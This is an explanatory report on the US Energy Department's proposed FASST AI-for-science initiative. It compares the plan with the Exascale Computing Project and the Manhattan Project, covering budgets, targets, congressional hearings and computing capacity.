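# The Exascale Computing Project and the Manhattan Project as models for the Energy Department's FASST initiative

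## What FASST proposed and which precedents its advocates cited

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a proposal by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build AI systems for scientific research, energy and national security at its 17 national laboratories. The department put the idea to Congress in September 2023 and announced it publicly in May 2024. A Senate bill would have authorised $12 billion for FASST over five years, but Congress never passed it, and the Genesis Mission replaced FASST in November 2025. Advocates of FASST cited two earlier federal projects as precedents: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Exascale Computing Project, which spent about $1.8 billion over seven years on software and component designs for a new class of supercomputer.

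### Laboratories, models and exaflops

DOE is the federal government's largest supporter of research in the physical sciences. The government owns nearly all of the department's laboratories, and contractors such as universities and companies run them. In *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing* (2023), Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who then chaired the Senate energy committee, put their workforce at over 70,000. The Office of Science, which funds open research, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, operate most of the department's large computers.

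FASST centred on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT runs on one. DOE wanted models trained on scientific data as well as text. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked his audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

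An exaflop is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second on 64-bit numbers, the precision that long scientific simulations need. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed this mark in May 2022. AI training can use much less precise numbers, and the same chips can process more of them each second. An AI exaflop is the same count at that lower precision, so any given machine has more AI exaflops than exaflops. Most of FASST's targets come from Rick Stevens, an associate director of Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and a leading advocate of the programme. His slide presentation from May 2024, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, equates ten times the department's existing exascale capacity with 200 AI exaflops, which implies about 20 at the time. It does not specify the precision, and halving the number of bits roughly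 doubles the count, so the computing targets are imprecise.

### From workshops to a Senate bill

The proposal grew out of seven "town hall" meetings that the laboratories held over four years. More than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies took part, according to *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023). After the early meetings, a DOE advisory committee recommended a major programme in 2020. Language models then advanced quickly, and the organisers arranged the 2022 workshops around six uses of AI, including robotic laboratories, faster substitutes for conventional simulations, and foundation models. The resulting report, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in May 2023.

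Turk took the proposal to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on 7 September 2023. Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, shows that he presented FASST by name and described it as the strategic plan for AI that Manchin had just said the department needed. The public launch followed on 7 May 2024 at a technology exhibition in Washington. On 10 July, Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the bill's funding as $2.4 billion a year for five years. Six days later, DOE released the roadmap, in which it promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Dabbs (2024) noted in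 *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the plan depended on Congress for funding.

At his committee's second hearing, on 12 September 2024, Manchin said the bill would set up AI research hubs at the laboratories, develop foundation models for energy and national security, check the safety of new language models and create a programme to evaluate AI risks. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which all sell computing hardware or chip designs, sent a letter of support. The letter appears in the official record, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

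Manchin reported the bill from committee to the full Senate on 21 November 2024 with a substitute text, and the Senate placed it on its calendar. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill tracker, lists no later action and no recorded vote. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A separate DOE AI bill from September 2024, with much smaller funding of $300 million a year according to AGORA's summary, also failed to become law.

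Even if the bill had passed, it would not have secured the funding, because a bill of this kind authorises spending and Congress provides the money through separate appropriations acts. In November 2024 Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, still described the $12 billion as a budget that FASST had "an eye towards" (*FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, 2024). The laboratories already had early foundation-model projects, including AuroraGPT at Argonne. FASST's old web address now shows the Department of Energy's page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the Trump administration's official name for all AI.

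### The four parts and their targets

FASST had four parts: data, computing, models and applications. The laboratories would turn their scientific records into training data, build machines to train on it, produce foundation models for particular fields and adapt those models to hundreds or thousands of DOE tasks. Stevens's slides showed two families of models, one for open science and one for national security, with the existing exascale machines as infrastructure for both. He listed eleven possible models, ranging from materials chemistry and particle physics to the power grid and nuclear security.

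The yearly targets in his plan were these:

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Stevens warned that data preparation would slow the whole effort to the speed at which the laboratories produced tokens. He aimed for 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, compared with roughly 15 trillion each for GPT-4 and Llama 3, two leading models of the time. The total was a rough sum of allocations to 15 fields, and Stevens put a question mark after it. The allocations included 100 trillion each for particle accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors, but only 3 trillion for computer science. He expected only about 100 trillion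 tokens in the first few years, which would have left nine-tenths of the total for the remaining years. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told the 2024 hearing that people underestimate the work of preparing data, and that scientific data is of little use for training until someone has organised it and, in some cases, labelled it.

The computing target follows from simple arithmetic. Stevens used a common rule that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers that a model learns. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

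6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

A machine that sustained 10 AI exaflops would train one such model in a little over 100 days. Training ten a year would take about 28 AI exaflops running continuously, more than the roughly 20 that Stevens's figures imply for all of DOE's exascale capacity, and real machines run well below their rated speed. This was the reason for proposing dedicated training machines, which would keep AI from crowding simulations off the existing ones. Stevens wanted 200 AI exaflops for training within a few years and another 200, spread over about ten sites, to run the finished models for users.

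Stevens estimated the staff at about 2,000 full-time positions. He thought much of the work was engineering and needed a formal project structure to keep hundreds of activities on one schedule. Hiring might have been harder than the plan allowed for. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's office for emerging technologies, told the 2024 hearing that companies pay "quite a lot more" than the laboratories do, and Gleason said that Oak Ridge lost many of its people to industry. Stevens's slides include no prices and are sometimes inconsistent. For example, one calls for 100 applications, while the yearly targets stop at 60. The slides are best read as a well-placed advocate's statement of ambition.

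### The case for building it in government

Companies were already building large models in 2023, so FASST's advocates had to explain why the government should build its own. In his written testimony to the committee, Stevens conceded that researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible, wherever those are the best tool and the open nature of their use causes no problem. He based his case for government models on specialised data, reliability, secret work and the need for a neutral judge of AI risk.

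Stevens claimed that DOE held thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had trained on, and that commercial systems would never train deeply on it. The quantity is plausible because DOE runs particle accelerators and the largest scientific computers. The prediction is weaker because DOE controls access to much of this data and could share it with a company under contract. Having that much data would be a strong reason to pay the laboratories to prepare it, but would not settle whether they should also train the models.

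DOE needed reliable models because it wanted to use AI for jobs in which an error could be dangerous, such as running complex equipment. Stevens asked for models with known training data and outputs that scientists could check at scale. Fu made the same point about the electricity grid in 2024, contrasting scientific data of known origin with the internet data used to train commercial models. Clean data helps but does not by itself make a model dependable. Asked in 2023 about making models reliably follow human values, Stevens replied that companies, laboratories and universities all lacked a method. His 2024 slides still listed how to assess a model's scientific knowledge as an open question.

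The argument from secrecy is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons work involves data that cannot leave classified networks, so public chatbots can't be used for it. Stevens wanted the most powerful models inside secure enclaves, where staff could develop, use and test them. DOE would have to host and adapt advanced models to do this, but it would need to train them from scratch only if no company would supply one on acceptable terms.

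Stevens also described DOE as a "trusted neutral party" that could assess other developers' models. By his count, more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. That was too many for people to examine by hand, so the assessors would need supercomputers and AI systems. Turk (2023), in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, added that companies cannot know all the relevant threats, because much of the information belongs to the intelligence agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration was already testing both open and proprietary models by the 2024 hearing. The need for such assessments is a good reason for the government to keep its own experts and machines. But FASST would also have made DOE a major developer of models, with products and a budget to defend, which could have made it a less neutral assessor.

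Manchin also argued that fields such as nuclear security and genomics did not yet have an established commercial market for AI. When Murkowski asked about landslides and thawing permafrost in Alaska, Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures answered that private firms often lack both the incentive and the data to build AI tools for such problems. This is a strong argument for public funding, but it would justify many small projects just as readily as one very large one.

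### Duplication and the National Science Foundation

Manchin also favoured DOE as a way to save money. At the 2023 hearing he urged Congress to expand existing programmes and not to create "duplicative new programs at other agencies". He did not specify an agency until a year later, when he named the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. He said DOE already had the supercomputers and the people to run them, and asked the witnesses whether the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, had directed money to NSF to recreate what DOE was already doing.

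None of them took up the complaint. Fu described NSF as the agency for grants, training and the future workforce, and DOE as one that tackles specific problems with large teams and facilities. She pointed to the National AI Research Resource, an NSF effort to give researchers access to computing. DOE had kept Summit, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, running past its planned life to support that effort. When Manchin pressed her on whether NSF was taking something away from DOE, she repeated that the two were "very, very complementary". Gleason agreed and said his laboratory relied heavily on NSF to train its future staff. Kaushik distinguished NSF's basic research from DOE's work on national security and ambitious applied goals.

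No one from NSF testified, and Fu had reason to avoid a public quarrel with a partner agency. Even so, she and Gleason declined to endorse Manchin's argument, though they worked for the side that stood to gain from it. Their answer supports a large role for DOE in AI, but not paying for that role out of NSF's budget.

### Who cited which precedent

The Manhattan Project comparison came most directly from Stevens. In his written testimony of September 2023, he told senators that "an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project will be needed" for the country to lead in AI for science and security. By this he meant thousands of scientists and engineers at centres across the country finishing an enormous task in a very short time. He noted that leading AI groups already worked at the scale of 1,000 researchers and developers on a small number of models. He left the comparison out of his spoken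 statement that day.

Stevens, who had spent three decades on supercomputers, did not offer the Exascale Computing Project as a template for FASST in his testimony. He never named the project there, and he mentioned exascale machines only as equipment that an AI programme could use. However, *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, an October 2023 laboratory briefing by Stevens (the first-named author), Carter and colleagues, listed the project among the large integrated efforts whose experience DOE could draw on.

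Others at the 2023 hearing did hold up exascale as the model. Manchin credited the $1.8 billion programme with winning back the lead in supercomputing from China and told colleagues to build on it. Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) gave the warmest praise, calling the Exascale Computing Initiative, the wider effort that included buying the machines, "a model of success". HPE had a direct interest. It built all three of DOE's exascale computers, and it and Cray, a supercomputer maker it later acquired, were among the companies that shared $258 million in federal development grants (Wheeler, 2023, *Statement of Andrew Wheeler*). Wheeler also told the committee that ordinary servers and the public cloud were neither efficient nor sufficient for large AI models, which amounted to a case for HPE's products. His evidence is therefore much less useful for deciding whether the government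 should repeat the partnership than for learning what it built.

In his written testimony, Turk cited the Manhattan Project as evidence that the country could mobilise its scientific talent for a race, and the Exascale Computing Project, with its team of over 1,000, as evidence that the Department of Energy could still organise work on a large scale. He also wrote, "Unlike the Manhattan Project, we are not starting from zero on AI." The exascale precedent has outlasted FASST, and the department still cites the project on its Super Intelligence page as part of its record of working with industry.

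Manchin himself invoked the Manhattan Project at the 2024 hearing, where he spoke of "a new kind of technological race". As evidence, he presented a chart of each country's share of high-quality research papers as a measure of capability. In AI, China had 37 per cent and the United States 13 per cent. Kaushik, who was at least as worried about China, told the hearing that no single measure gives a full picture and that American companies' best models were "undisputedly in the lead".

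Companies held that lead, which complicates the exascale comparison in particular. DOE had set the direction and pace of supercomputing, but Lockwood argued that industry was ahead in AI investment, scale and innovation, and that the department would have to "jump on a train that is already moving".

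## The Exascale Computing Project: how it worked and what carries over to AI

The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) began in October 2016, when DOE was still one of the customers that determined how the fastest computers were designed. The Office of Science and the National Nuclear Security Administration ran it together. The planned machines would get most of their speed from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, and scientific programs written for ordinary processors needed extensive rewriting to use them. *Lattice QCD Application Development within the US DOE Exascale Computing Project* (2017), an early account from one of the physics teams, gives the goal as a fifty-fold increase in application performance, with an exascale machine planned for 2023.

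### Money, teams and rules

Lori Diachin, who directed the project, put its total cost at $1,812.3 million in her final report to DOE's advisers, *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (2024). That figure leaves out much of the cost of exascale computing, because the department bought the computers under separate contracts. The contract for Aurora, Argonne's machine, was worth more than $500 million, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer*.

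About 1,000 people at 15 laboratories worked on 81 research projects, as Diachin (2023), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting*, reported. They belonged to three strands:

- **Applications.** Some two dozen teams rewrote or built simulation programs for subjects such as wind farms, reactors, earthquakes and nuclear weapons. Six co-design centres made components that several of these programs needed.
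- **Software.** About 250 people worked on 70 shared libraries and tools, according to *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2023). They had to support applications that were still changing, on computers that did not yet exist.
- **Hardware and integration.** This strand paid companies for early design work and got the finished software running at the laboratories' computing centres.

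Six companies received the design contracts, under a programme named PathForward, and agreed to 267 milestones in total. DOE had run similar, smaller programmes before. Diachin traced several parts of the exascale machines to PathForward and these earlier programmes, including AMD's processor designs and Slingshot, the network that Cray developed to connect thousands of processors. The companies could then sell the resulting technology to other customers. The June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) ranks the 500 fastest computers whose operators submit a test result. Six of the top ten machines use Slingshot, including three in Italy and Switzerland.

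DOE managed all this under Order 413.3B, its rulebook for large construction projects. Managers gave each piece of work a budgeted value and a date, then compared the value of finished work with the schedule and with the money spent. The project closed with a schedule ratio of 1.00 and a cost ratio of 1.02, so it finished on its revised schedule and slightly under budget. The rules did not suit research well. Diachin acknowledged that they were a heavy burden on the teams at first, and that combining the Office of Science's construction money with the nuclear agency's operating money complicated jointly funded contracts such as PathForward.

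### Results against the targets

The order also required key performance parameters, which are measurable targets that a project must meet to count as complete. ECP had four:

| Target | Needed to pass | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Applications running at least 50 times faster (of 11) | 6 | 9 |
| Other applications solving a new exascale problem (of 14) | 7 | 10 |
| Points for putting shared software to use (of 68) | 34 | 55 |
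| PathForward milestones (of 267) | 214 | 267 |

Outside experts reviewed the application results, and each review took one to three months. The pass marks were lenient, since ECP could have met the first three if about half of the work had succeeded, but the teams comfortably exceeded them.

The nine successful speed-ups ranged from 70 to 3,467 times, with a median of 334. Faster hardware accounts for part of this. Titan, Oak Ridge's main machine when ECP began, scored 17.6 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on the standard ranking test, and Frontier scored 1,102 in 2022, about 63 times as much. An application that sped up 70 times had improved roughly as much as the hardware, which is hard because real programs seldom run as well as the test. Gains of several hundred times also required better algorithms and code.

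Much of that improvement came from teams working on each other's problems. The power-grid team, for example, had to solve long sequences of equations whose structure suited GPUs poorly. Specialists from two mathematical software teams worked with them on new solvers, one of which became the first of its kind to run entirely on GPUs from different manufacturers. The particle-accelerator team built its program on a co-design centre's library, which concentrates computing effort where a simulation needs detail. The program ran more than 500 times faster than the 2016 baseline.

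ECP also packaged its libraries as the Extreme-scale Scientific Software Stack (E4S), a free collection that developers test together so that its parts work on many kinds of machine. By February 2024, E4S contained more than 120 products, and the Defense Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had adopted it. The product count and adoption are measures of the software's readiness. *The Scientific Impact of the Exascale Computing Project*, the introduction to a journal issue on early results, proposes judging the project by a harder test, the scientific and engineering advances it made possible.

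### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

Frontier reached exascale in May 2022, a year ahead of the 2017 plan, but some ECP teams did not have access to the full system until April 2023. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023), an account of the preparations at Oak Ridge, credits close collaboration between the manufacturers, the computing centre and the application teams. Early access to test hardware exposed faults first, then missing features, then slow performance.

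Aurora had a much harder history. Argonne and Intel announced it in April 2015 as a $200 million, 180-petaflop machine to be delivered at the end of 2018, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication. Intel then abandoned the processor at the centre of the design. DOE and Intel replaced the order with the $500 million exascale machine, due in 2021, but Intel had manufacturing problems with the new chips too. DOE accepted that Oak Ridge would reach exascale first, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*. Intel's federal division took a $300 million write-off in 2021. Installation finished in June 2023, and ECP's teams got full access that November, about a month before their technical work was due to end.

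The project survived this because it did not depend on a single manufacturer. The 16 Office of Science applications that met their targets all did so on Frontier, which uses AMD chips. Late access to the machines still forced two three-month extensions, which cost about $58 million. El Capitan, the nuclear agency's machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was still under construction when Diachin gave her final report in May 2024. It now scores 1.809 exaflops, compared with 1.353 for Frontier and 1.012 for Aurora.

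### The claim about China

The dates do not support Manchin's claim that the programme won back the lead from China. In Rev's transcript, he says China was ahead until his committee authorised the work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | China's Sunway TaihuLight takes first place |
| October 2016 | DOE launches ECP |
| June 2018 | Summit, at Oak Ridge, takes first place |
| September 2018 | The president signs the authorising act |
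| June 2020 | Japan's Fugaku takes first place |
| May 2022 | Frontier takes first place |
| June 2026 | China's LineShine takes first place |

Three months before the act became law, Summit put the United States in first place in the TOP500 ranking for the first time since November 2012 (TOP500, 2018). ECP was not responsible for that either. TOP500's *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be America’s First Exascale System* lists Summit under an earlier DOE purchasing programme. Frontier took first place in 2022 from Japan, which had held it for two years (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2022).

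The act did little to start the work. HPCwire's *Congress Passes DOE Research and Innovation Act* (2018) described it as a law that "essentially authorizes many existing" activities of the department, and ECP was nearly two years old by then. The U.S. Congress' *American Super Computing Leadership Act of 2017* (2018), the amended law that contains the exascale provisions, sensibly required at least two machine architectures, competitive selection of partners and annual reports on funding and milestones. FASST's supporters put much of their effort into an authorising bill, but ECP shows that a DOE computing programme can begin without one if the department has money and existing legal authority.

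Frontier also took first place in a ranking that China had stopped entering. An unnamed Chinese scientist said in South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* that the country's institutions had halted submissions indefinitely because of tensions with Washington, which had put at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organisations on an export blacklist. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale machines running, one of them for over a year. "We know they exist," Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, said in South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. He had no test results for them, so nobody outside China could tell whether Frontier was faster.

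China returned to the top of the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that scored 2.198 exaflops, over 20 per cent more than El Capitan. It kept first place in November (Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026)). Its builders used Chinese processors and no GPUs. The fairest version of Manchin's claim is that DOE's exascale effort gave the United States the fastest publicly tested computers for four years.

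LineShine also shows how poorly this ranking measures AI capacity. It came fourth, with 7.92 exaflops, on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic. Frontier and Aurora had each exceeded 10 exaflops on that test by May 2024. Most of the hardware that companies use for AI does not appear in the ranking.

### What carries over

ECP's method of coordinating separate teams is the part most likely to carry over to AI, and it does not depend on how fast AI advances. Diachin's lessons included making integration a condition of success, so that a library team earned credit only when others used its work, and giving teams milestones that they could meet only together. FASST would have needed to do the same, because its models depended on data preparation and its applications depended on the models. A laboratory could count a dataset as finished only once another team had trained a useful model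 on it.

Co-design transfers less well, because it relied on DOE being a large customer. The department could influence supercomputer design with a few hundred million dollars because it was also about to buy three of the machines. In AI it is a small buyer. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November supercomputer ranking, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has deployed computing power equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025. Frontier has nearly 40,000 GPUs of an older type. DOE could still pay for features that AI companies have little reason to want, such as fast 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, but it can no longer expect to steer mainstream chip design.

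The fixed target is the weakest part of the analogy. Software that simulates a particle accelerator solved much the same equations in 2023 as in 2016, so the fifty-fold speedup ECP chose as its goal in 2016 was still meaningful seven years later. AI has no such stable measure. An AI project of ECP's length that set out in 2023 to match GPT-4 would have an outdated target well before it finished.

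One reply is that managers can revise the milestones. Stevens's yearly targets, for example, called for updated models from 2029, trained partly on synthetic data. ECP was also more flexible than its rules suggest. After fixing the baseline in 2019, its managers approved 366 formal changes worth a total of $107.3 million, or about 6 per cent of the budget. These changes altered dates, spending and the scope of individual tasks, but not the fifty-fold goal.

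Yearly revision would help only if the new targets accounted for progress elsewhere. Most of Stevens's targets were counts of hubs, models, users and AI exaflops, and the laboratories could have met every one while commercial systems did the same scientific work better. A better target would require each DOE model to beat the best available commercial system on unseen problems from its own field, and the effort would end if the model kept failing.

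### After the funding ended

In September 2018, the month of the authorising act, DOE asked its computing advisers which parts of ECP to keep after the project ended. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee answered in a report, ASCAC (2020). The transition still went badly for many teams. Diachin reported that the lack of a coordinated plan distracted staff and drove away key people, and that the project's leaders spent considerable effort limiting the damage. By May 2024 only about half of the application teams had at least 50 per cent of their former funding. This money came from a mix of DOE offices and laboratory funds, generally for different work, and many teams had dispersed.

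The shared software fared better. DOE funded the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software, a group of stewardship organisations, to maintain and test the libraries. A company also supports E4S. The reviewers who approved ECP's completion in April 2024 still stressed that sustaining the software should be a priority.

An AI programme would face this problem sooner. A foundation model loses its value once a better one is available, and replacing it means paying for another training run, whereas a mathematical library can stay useful for decades with modest maintenance. Diachin also found that absorbing existing research programmes into ECP had favoured short-term goals over long-term ones. Both are good reasons to fund AI at the laboratories as a continuing activity and to reserve the construction-style rules for parts with a clear end, such as buying a computer or preparing a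 dataset.

### Training models on exascale machines

Stevens's benchmark for a large training run, 10 AI exaflops sustained for 100 days of 86,400 seconds each, comes to

10 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

This was just under 10^26, the level at which a 2023 White House order required developers to report their training runs. It is also close to the most that DOE's machines could have done. Frontier and Aurora scored 10.2 and 10.6 exaflops on the lower-precision test in May 2024, and Stevens's total of about 20 may come from adding those scores. Training usually runs slower than such a test.

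The run would also have displaced a lot of science. By the end of 2023, ECP's teams had used about 10.1 million node-hours on Frontier. The machine is made up of roughly 9,400 nodes, so that equals about 45 days of the whole computer. A single 100-day training run would have taken more than twice as much computing time as the project's 361 users had used in total, which supports Stevens's case for separate AI machines.

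Companies seldom disclose how much computing they spend on their leading models, so a comparison with 2026 has to be indirect. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, Stevens's run needs 25,000 such chips, or less than 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock. A company using 1 per cent of the stock for the same 100 days would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, six times as many. This comparison illustrates scale and is not an estimate for any particular model, but it shows that a run at the limit of DOE's 2024 machines would be modest by 2026 industry standards.

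The AI work ECP completed was far smaller and more specialised. In a final extension costing $1.8 million, four teams applied machine learning to wind turbines, fusion plasmas, climate models and reactor materials. The materials team automated the training of models that predict how atoms in tungsten alloys interact, cutting development time from weeks to hours. It trained them in a day on Perlmutter, a pre-exascale machine in California, and used such models in simulations of how a candidate material would survive inside a fusion reactor, which took only four days of Frontier's time.

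AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to build a general model for science, was the laboratories' closest counterpart to a commercial system. Stevens's slides describe eight working groups, covering tasks from data preparation and training to evaluation and distribution. They give no model size, amount of training or test scores, so they offer no evidence that it could compete with commercial models. For comparison, the slides list 327 authors for Llama 3, Meta's open model. Stevens advised DOE's scientists to start building applications on open models at once rather than wait for the laboratories to catch up, and to swap in better models as they appeared.

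## The Manhattan Project and the laboratories it left behind

FASST's advocates used the Manhattan Project to argue that AI needs a national effort of similar scale and speed, and that the laboratories that grew out of the project are the right place for it. Either claim could be true without the other. The laboratories might do valuable AI work on an ordinary research budget, and a wartime-scale effort might take place mostly inside companies.

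### The wartime record

The Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan Engineer District in June 1942, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, and the first bomb test followed in July 1945. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison for Congress, puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. The original estimate was $148 million, but it ran only to 1944. In its most expensive year, the project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of national output.

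Employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, less than two years after the work began in earnest. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. The total is much higher than the peak because so many workers left and had to be replaced. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, had a turnover of about 20 per cent a month.

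Most of the money went on factories. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that the uranium bomb needed. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale. The project therefore built plants for three methods at Oak Ridge, and reactors at Hanford to make plutonium, an alternative bomb material. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives these costs to the end of 1945:

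| Site | Purpose | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium, by gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium, by electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Uranium, by thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% |
| Hanford | Plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Heavy-water plants | Backup in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors | $27 million | 1% |
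| Los Alamos | Bomb design | $74 million | 4% |

Industrial contractors such as Kellex and Union Carbide were important from the start. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein makes the same point about Germany, whose physicists understood much of the science but never reached industrial production.

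General Leslie Groves ran the project under a single military command, with freedoms that no peacetime programme could expect. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check". Groves put speed ahead of economy. After the July 1945 test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from one bomb into several bombs of a more efficient design, but Groves refused because he wanted the weapon ready as soon as possible.

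### FASST's budget on the wartime scale

The Senate bill offered far less than the "similar scale and investment" that Stevens had sought. Converting the Manhattan Project's cost to today's dollars is inexact. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives a range of $30 billion to $50 billion, and the table uses the $36 billion in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026).

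| Measure | Manhattan Project | FASST |
|---|---|---|
| Total over five years, today's dollars | about $36 billion | $12 billion |
| Average year | about $7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Share of national output | 0.4% (peak year) | about 0.008% |
| Staff | 125,310 (peak) | about 2,000 |

The share of national output is the better measure of commitment, because the economy is now far larger. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that 0.4 per cent of output would be about $122 billion a year. FASST would have received about one-fiftieth of that. It would have started with laboratories that already had staff and supercomputers, whereas Groves had to build almost everything. Counting those assets would not close the gap, however, because the exascale machines and software together cost only a few billion dollars.

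FASST was closer in staff size to Los Alamos, which employed a couple of thousand people at most, than to the Manhattan Project as a whole. The nearest AI counterparts to the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants are data centres, which companies are already building. TechRadar reported an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater Associates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is more than five times the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of FASST's annual budget in less than a day and a half.

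This spending may not last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of 2026 analyses, projects that capital spending by those four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Even so, the four could cut their spending by 99 per cent and still spend more than twice the bill's budget for FASST.

### One weapon and a general technology

The Manhattan Project and later energy programmes also differed in ways that more money would not have changed. Stine was writing about energy research, which politicians also like to compare to the Manhattan Project, but two of the tests apply equally well to AI: whether a programme has a concrete goal, and who will use the result. The wartime goal was a bomb, and the government was the only customer. Energy programmes had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and their products had to compete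 in a market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed large projects too uncertain for industry, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and it ran into environmental and administrative trouble.

FASST lacked a concrete goal. Its models and applications ranged from particle physics to the power grid, and no single test could have shown that it had worked. This made it harder to copy the wartime practice of pursuing several methods at once. Groves could justify three ways of enriching uranium because they all served the same goal and he could measure each plant's output. A manager with separate models for materials, fusion and the grid has no common measure for deciding which deserves more money.

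The government would be the only user of a FASST model for nuclear weapons work, so the laboratories could specify what it had to do. A model for designing batteries, however, would succeed only if manufacturers used its results. Most of FASST's civilian work was therefore more like energy research than like the Manhattan Project.

During the war the government also controlled the essential materials, including the only supply of plutonium, and much of the knowledge. The project's patent officers recorded 5,600 inventions, from the processing of raw ore to the finished bomb, and approved about 2,100 patent applications, many of them secret. In AI, by contrast, companies own most of the computing power and can outbid the laboratories for staff.

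To recreate its wartime position, the government would have to take control of private resources. Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" in roughly these terms, as a government project that pools companies' computing power and invests, as a share of national output, at the peak rate of either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. In mid-2025 they estimated that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, more than 2,000 times the benchmark run in Stevens's plan. They assumed strong political support and warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. Stevens proposed partnerships that would have left companies in control of their own computers and staff.

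### Work that companies might not do

The advocates' best reply is that private spending, however large, may not meet every public need. This reply is strongest for classified work and for science without a commercial market. Since Stevens made that case in 2023, however, companies have moved into classified work. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The agreement weakens the claim that no company would supply such a model, though it does not show that a commercial model can do everything weapons scientists need. A supplier could also raise its price, withdraw a model or object to some uses. The laboratories can reduce those risks by keeping open models as a fallback, which costs far less than training a leading model from scratch.

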